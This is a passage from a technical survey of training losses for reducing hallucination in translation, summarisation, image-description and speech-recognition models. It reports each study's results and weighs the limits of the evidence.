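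An unannounced deduction also favoured the check (0.43 to 0.52), so most of the change in incentive comes from the deduction itself. Announcing it still helped the models decide when to abstain. Without the check, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But with deductions of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by never answering. The experiment cannot show whether training on such a score would fix this. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be.

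### The cost of abstaining

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that any loss or reward that relies on abstaining works well only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to decide which answers to withhold.

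In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Its confidence scores rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time. Yona and colleagues find that published methods mostly achieve between 70% and 85% on realistic factual questions. Even at 85%, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers. The loss becomes negligible only at about 95%.

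They conclude that developers will often be unwilling to lose correct answers by making models abstain, and suggest that models instead give uncertain answers with a suitable hedge. They count only confident errors as hallucinations. Hedging would keep the correct answers, but it creates a problem for fine-tuning on fixed references, because whether "probably 1912" is the right wording depends on how sure a particular model is, and that changes as the model learns. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels have the same limitation, because they record what PaLM 2-S did not know before fine-tuning began.

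## 2025 to 2026: modified losses in large models that work from a source

Translation, summarisation, image description and transcription all start from a source, so hallucination again means content that the source does not support. Large pretrained models now do all of these tasks, and researchers have adapted several of the earlier losses for these models, often using the model's own mistakes as training examples. Most of the experiments use fairly small models from 2023, such as Llama 2, so the rates below do not describe the best current systems.

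### How often large translation models hallucinate

In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro and colleagues studied more than 100 translation directions in 2023. They found hallucinations mainly in languages with little training data and in translations out of English.

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, to translate about 473,000 English news sentences into each of five languages. A trained model scored how close each translation was in meaning to its source, from 1 to 5, and they flagged translations scoring 2.5 or less as hallucinations. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.

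Under this rule, ALMA hallucinated on 0.127% of sentences on average, from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. NLLB-3.3B, a conventional encoder-decoder model, averaged 1.74%, with 93% of its hallucinations in Chinese. These rates are far below the 35% that Müller and colleagues found, but their model translated unfamiliar kinds of text and their rule was looser. Raising the rule's cut-off from 2.5 to 3 increases ALMA's rate more than eightfold, to 1.07%.

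Few source sentences caused hallucinations in more than one language. Quotation marks, web addresses and words in capitals made hallucinations more likely, but in different languages. Most hallucinations were repetitive. For example, given the fragment "In addition to the No.", ALMA wrote in Czech that besides number 1 there are also numbers 2, 3, 4 and so on. Hallucinated translations averaged 839 characters, compared with 150 for other translations.

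### Preferring a sound translation to a hallucinated one

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same source, one better than the other. People often choose the better output, but Tang and colleagues built their pairs automatically:

1. ALMA translated about 25 million news sentences, and the meaning score picked out the hallucinations.
2. For each hallucination, ALMA generated 40 new translations by random sampling, leaving out any token with a probability below 0.02.
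3. A second similarity model chose the candidate closest to the source, and the pair went into the training set if that candidate passed the hallucination test.

On development data, this found an acceptable translation for 99.6% of the hallucinations. The final set had 16,612 pairs. Leaving out a small term that gives more weight to pairs with a large difference in quality, the loss is

$$L = -\log P(y^{+} \mid x) - \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y^{+} \mid x)}{P(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

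where $y^{+}$ is the sound translation, $y^{-}$ is the hallucinated one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The first term is ordinary log loss. If the model considers the hallucination 22,000 times as probable as the sound translation, the second term is 1.31. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally probable and to 0.31 when the sound translation is 22,000 times as probable.

The second term depends only on the ratio, so the model can lower it by making both translations less probable. This may explain why training on that term alone increased hallucinations in Russian from 186 to 83,836, although it removed about 90% of them in the other four languages. Training only on the log loss for the sound translations made hallucination more common in Czech, German and Icelandic. Training on both terms reduced hallucination sharply in every language.

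Training only on the new pairs lowered COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, from 81.8 to 80.8. Mixing in pairs from ALMA's earlier training brought it back to 81.6 and kept the average hallucination rate at 0.005%, a reduction of 96%. The table gives the results for this mixed version:

| Target language | Hallucinations before | Share that were repetitive | Hallucinations after |
|---|---|---|---|
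| Czech | 179 | 74.9% | 4 |
| German | 39 | 76.9% | 1 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 58.2% | 35 |
| Russian | 196 | 60.7% | 0 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 86.2% | 80 |

Shorter output explains part of this improvement, because a translation that no longer repeats itself is shorter. But in every language, the reduction was larger than the share of hallucinations that were repetitive, so the model must also have produced fewer non-repetitive ones.

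The same meaning score was used to select the training pairs and measure the result, which could exaggerate the gain. A separate program that detects only repetition found a similar reduction, from 0.81% to 0.06%. Milder errors fell by a smaller proportion. With the cut-off at 3, the rate dropped by about three quarters, from 1.07% to 0.27%.

Hallucination also fell in translations into French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the fine-tuning data. The average rate dropped from 0.273% to 0.030%, with a small loss of quality in French. However, the source sentences were all English news, so the experiment does not test unfamiliar subject matter.

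Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs, but hallucinations were so rare that finding enough of them required 25 million translations. The alternative is to check each translation while the system is in use and redo the bad ones. This brought the hallucination rate to 0.002%, but it makes the system slower and more complicated.

### Unfaithful text from two models

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, apply preference training to summaries and to descriptions of tables. Their aim resembles that of CLIFF, the earlier contrastive method, but they do not need tools for finding and replacing names. They fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the training data, then use it to write unfaithful outputs for the other half. At each step, the program takes the next token from the fine-tuned model with probability $1-\alpha$. With probability $\alpha$, it takes the token from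 the original pretrained model, which does not receive the source:

$$y_t^{-} \sim (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid y^{-}_{<t}, x) + \alpha\,P_{\text{pretrained}}(\cdot \mid y^{-}_{<t})$$

The resulting text is fluent but departs from the source. One table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, taking office in 1874. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the text adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. At 0.5, the text has him as the 7th governor, taking office in 1974. At 0.8, the text is about a Japanese amateur astronomer's discovery.

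The model then learns to prefer the reference $y$ to the unfaithful output $y^{-}$:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y^{-} \mid x)}{P_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

$P_0$ is the fine-tuned model before this stage, so the loss measures how far each probability has moved from its starting value. If $\alpha$ is too low, the two texts are so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts repeating itself. If $\alpha$ is too high, the unfaithful text is easy to recognise and the model learns little. Duong and colleagues found that values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best.

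These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. AlignScore is an entailment measure for summaries. The entailment score for ToTTo, a set of Wikipedia tables, penalises both omissions and additions:

| Dataset and measure | Log loss | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, AlignScore | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
| XSum, ROUGE-L | 34.9 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| PubMed, AlignScore | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 |
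| PubMed, ROUGE-L | 24.6 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| ToTTo, entailment score | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| ToTTo, table content covered | 80.6 | 80.8 | 86.1 |

CLIFF helped little in these larger models, while SCOPE raised each faithfulness measure by at least five points. For tables, shorter output is unlikely to explain the gain, because SCOPE's descriptions covered more of the table's content. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions for faithfulness alone. They preferred SCOPE's in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

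The XSum result is harder to interpret. ROUGE-L fell by more than seven points, and Duong and colleagues observe that SCOPE tends to quote the article directly. Earlier work by Ladhak and colleagues suggests that extra copying alone could raise faithfulness, and the experiment included no control model that copied as much as SCOPE. It is also unclear whether the summaries became shorter.

An output can score highly and still contain invented details. One article reports that a Danish footballer named Fischer has joined Middlesbrough. The ordinary model's output named a different player, Nicklas Bendtner, and scored 0.4. SCOPE's output scored 82.65, but it called the player "Nicky Fischer" and said he had signed for an undisclosed fee. The article gives neither a first name nor any information about a fee.

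The experiment closest to a test on unfamiliar tasks trained the model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and evaluated it on ToTTo and XSum. Both faithfulness scores rose by only about 1.9 points, and ROUGE-L on XSum fell by 2.5. Most of SCOPE's benefit therefore seems to depend on training for the particular task.

### Unlearning the hallucinated words

RAGTruth is a collection of model responses based on supplied documents. People have marked the hallucinated words in it, so training can penalise those words alone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Control*, used it to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat with the loss

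$$L = -\lambda \sum_{t \in S} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in H} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $S$ contains the supported tokens and $H$ the hallucinated ones. The first term is log loss, and the second is log loss with its sign reversed, which teaches the model to avoid the marked words. Unlike the unlikelihood penalty, the second term has no lower limit, so it can easily overpower the first.

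The two terms often push the same weights in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues introduce SIFT, a method for combining the updates from both terms. For each weight matrix, SIFT compares the directions of the two updates. If they are nearly opposite, it breaks each update into its main components, adjusts all the components to be at right angles to one another, and applies them together. Otherwise it uses Muon, an existing optimiser that gives every component of an update equal strength.

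GPT-5.2 judged whether each response contained any hallucinated content. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, checked for damage to other abilities:

| Optimiser | Responses with hallucination | GSM8K | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.2% | 20.4% | – |
| AdamW, a standard optimiser | 39.1% | 17.4% | 8.1 minutes |
| Muon | 38.5% | 17.8% | 12.0 minutes |
| BLUR, which discards conflicting parts of an update | 44.3% | 15.4% | 8.6 minutes |
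| SIFT | 32.7% | 17.8% | 26.4 minutes |

With AdamW, the loss lowered the rate by 34 points, and SIFT lowered it by another six. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the supported words, so the contribution of the unlearning term is unknown. It could be small, since fine-tuning on supported text may by itself teach the model to stay closer to the documents.

The results also do not rule out that the model gave shorter or more cautious responses, which would contain fewer claims to get wrong. The training and test examples both came from RAGTruth, so Huang and colleagues did not test whether the improvement extends to other kinds of document. The drop of about 2.6 points on mathematics suggests some harm to performance outside the task.

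### Weighting words by their dependence on the image

Models that describe images often mention objects that are not there, such as a chair in a picture that contains only a sofa. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured how much each word depends on the image. (This is a different Shen from the one who introduced minimum risk training in translation.) They compared a token's probability $p_t$ given the image with its probability $p_t^{*}$ given a version almost completely covered in noise:

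$$d_t = \frac{p_t - p_t^{*}}{\max(p_t, p_t^{*})}$$

If the image raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, $d_t$ is 0.5. If it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, $d_t$ is −0.5. Most object words in the model's descriptions, right or wrong, had values near zero. For instance, once a description has begun the name "Nintendo Wii", the model completes it almost regardless of the image.

Their method starts halfway through training and multiplies each token's log loss by the weight

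$$\frac{T e^{\tau w_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{\tau w_j}}, \qquad w_t = \max(0, -d_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau = 0.5$. The average weight stays at 1. Tokens that the image makes *less* probable get the most weight, up to 1.65 times that of the others. This seems backwards, but Shen and colleagues explain that these are mostly not object words. Emphasising them weakens training on object words, which include many of the mistakes in the training descriptions.

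These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, after training on 150,000 examples. Recall is the share of the objects in the images that the descriptions mention:

| Training | Descriptions with an invented object | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 57.0% | 78.7% | 105.3 |
| More weight on tokens the image makes less probable | 48.8% | 77.6% | 99.8 |
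| More weight on tokens the image makes more probable | 52.2% | 79.3% | 99.6 |
| Training the model to stop earlier | 24.4% | 66.9% | 56.9 |
| Log loss without a random 20% of the examples | 50.4% | 78.3% | 99.3 |
| Log loss without the 10% of examples most dependent on the image | 44.4% | 76.9% | 100.8 |

The fourth row shows that a hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Training the model to stop earlier cut the rate by more than half, but the descriptions were barely half as long and missed many more of the objects. Reweighting had a much smaller effect on length and recall, so most of its gain did not come from shorter descriptions.

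The random-removal control casts more doubt on the benefit of reweighting. Leaving out a random fifth of the examples lowered the hallucination rate by 6.6 points, compared with 8.2 for reweighting, and gave slightly better recall. Each result comes from a single training run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference. In four other combinations of model and dataset, reweighting lowered the rate by only 3 to 4 points and changed recall by between −1.9 and +0.1 points.

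With the opposite weighting, recall rose in all five comparisons, but the share of descriptions with an invented object rose in only two and fell in three. The trade-off is therefore less regular than Shen and colleagues suggest when they conclude that this weighting increases both recall and hallucination.

The descriptions were all of photographs from COCO, the collection that also supplied LLaVA's training images. On POPE, a separate test that uses yes/no questions about images to detect invented objects, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 64.2% after training on the 150,000 examples. With a different training mixture, it rose only from 85.4% to 85.9%. The method added about 20% to training time but required no extra computation when the model was used.

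### Steadier representations and rebuilding the image

Agarwal and colleagues' idea of training translation models on perturbed sources has a counterpart for images. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, found that small changes to an image considerably altered the model's internal representation of it, and that hallucination increased with this instability. Their method, INFUSE, has two stages. The first masks random parts of each image in 100 different ways and averages the resulting representations. A contrastive loss pulls the representation of the full image towards this average. A similar loss pulls the representation of the model's response towards that of a human-corrected response and away from those of hallucinated ones. The second stage matches images with their descriptions and adds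 ordinary log loss.

Sarker and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of such changes. If moving an image's representation by one unit changes the output distribution by at most $L$ in total variation distance, a perturbation that moves it by $r$ changes the probability of hallucination by at most $Lr$. The bound limits how much hallucination can vary but, as they acknowledge, not how common it is, so a model that invents the same chair in every version of a picture still satisfies it.

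They trained on 2,000 examples and tested on separate benchmarks. On AMBER, which measures both invented objects and coverage of the real ones, the results were:

| Model | Invented objects, before | After stage 1 | After both stages | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% | 51.0%, 61.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.1% | 61.0%, 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 5.9% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 62.3%, 67.4% |

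Coverage rose in all three models, so the drop in hallucination did not come from mentioning fewer objects. By contrast, ordinary preference training on the same data lowered LLaVA-1.6's hallucination rate only to 6.3% and reduced coverage to 57.1%. CHiP, a more elaborate preference method, lowered the rate to 3.9% but reduced coverage to 55.4%.

This is the best evidence among the image methods that hallucination can be reduced without losing coverage or relying on one dataset. It is weaker evidence for the theory about stability, because most of the gain came in the second stage and the ablation does not include a model trained with that stage alone.

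Reconstructive visual instruction tuning (2024) revives source reconstruction. It combines log loss on the text with a loss for recovering a compressed form of the image from the language model's internal states at the image positions. Those positions come before the description, so an invented chair in the text cannot raise the reconstruction loss. Any benefit has to be indirect, through states that preserve more visual detail for the model to use when it generates the description.

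The reinforcement learning that developers use to improve reasoning about images and video also descends from minimum risk training. *DEEPO* (Zhuang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard algorithm improved a model on two image hallucination tests but made it slightly worse on a video test. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question. If they are all wrong, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from them. This happened for 12% of the questions on which the model's answers agreed most and 63% of those on which they agreed least.

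Confident mistakes are also hard to correct, because the training signal is weak when the model is confident. For a token with predicted probabilities $\pi_k$, the average squared size of the signal is $1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2$, before the reward scales it. This is 0.5 when two words are equally likely but only about 0.02 when one word has a probability of 0.99. To address this, Zhuang and colleagues give the model partial worked solutions for hard questions during training and strengthen the updates for confident tokens in answers that score below average.

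### Teaching Whisper to stay quiet

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, often writes sentences when nobody is speaking. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrains only some of its attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. The researchers switched heads off in turn to find those that contributed most to hallucination. They then fine-tuned the three worst heads in each decoder layer on recordings of noise paired with empty transcripts and froze all the other weights. Freezing acts as a regulariser and is the only protection for ordinary transcription, because the training data contain no speech. According to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Calm-Whisper was evaluated only on the large-v3 version of Whisper.

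*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) finds that adding noise to the training data is not enough. Of the models it compares, the one that hallucinated least on non-speech audio had a hallucination rate of 16.7% on silence, compared with 61.9% for Whisper large-v3. But it also recovered the fewest spoken phrases and deleted 58% of repeated speech. On the typical language in FLEURS, a multilingual test set, its character error rate was 1.26, meaning it made more errors than there were characters. It matched the original model on LibriSpeech, a set of English audiobook recordings, so testing on LibriSpeech alone would not have revealed this damage.

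As a remedy, the researchers collected 40,891 hallucinated phrases in 100 languages and generated synthetic speech of them. The model trains on this speech with the correct transcripts, and also on noise, so it has to use the sound and cannot succeed just by suppressing the phrases. The best version reduced hallucination on silence to 2.4% and raised recovery of spoken phrases from 69.8% to 82.7%. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose by 0.005, or one extra error in 200 words.

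Shorter output is the aim here when nobody is speaking, and the phrase test checks that the model has not just become silent. The original model wrote words on 99.9% of real recordings without voices, and the best version still did so on 47.8%. These errors can spread to other systems, because Distil-Whisper, Kotoba-Whisper and the speech dataset Granary all use Whisper's transcripts as training labels.
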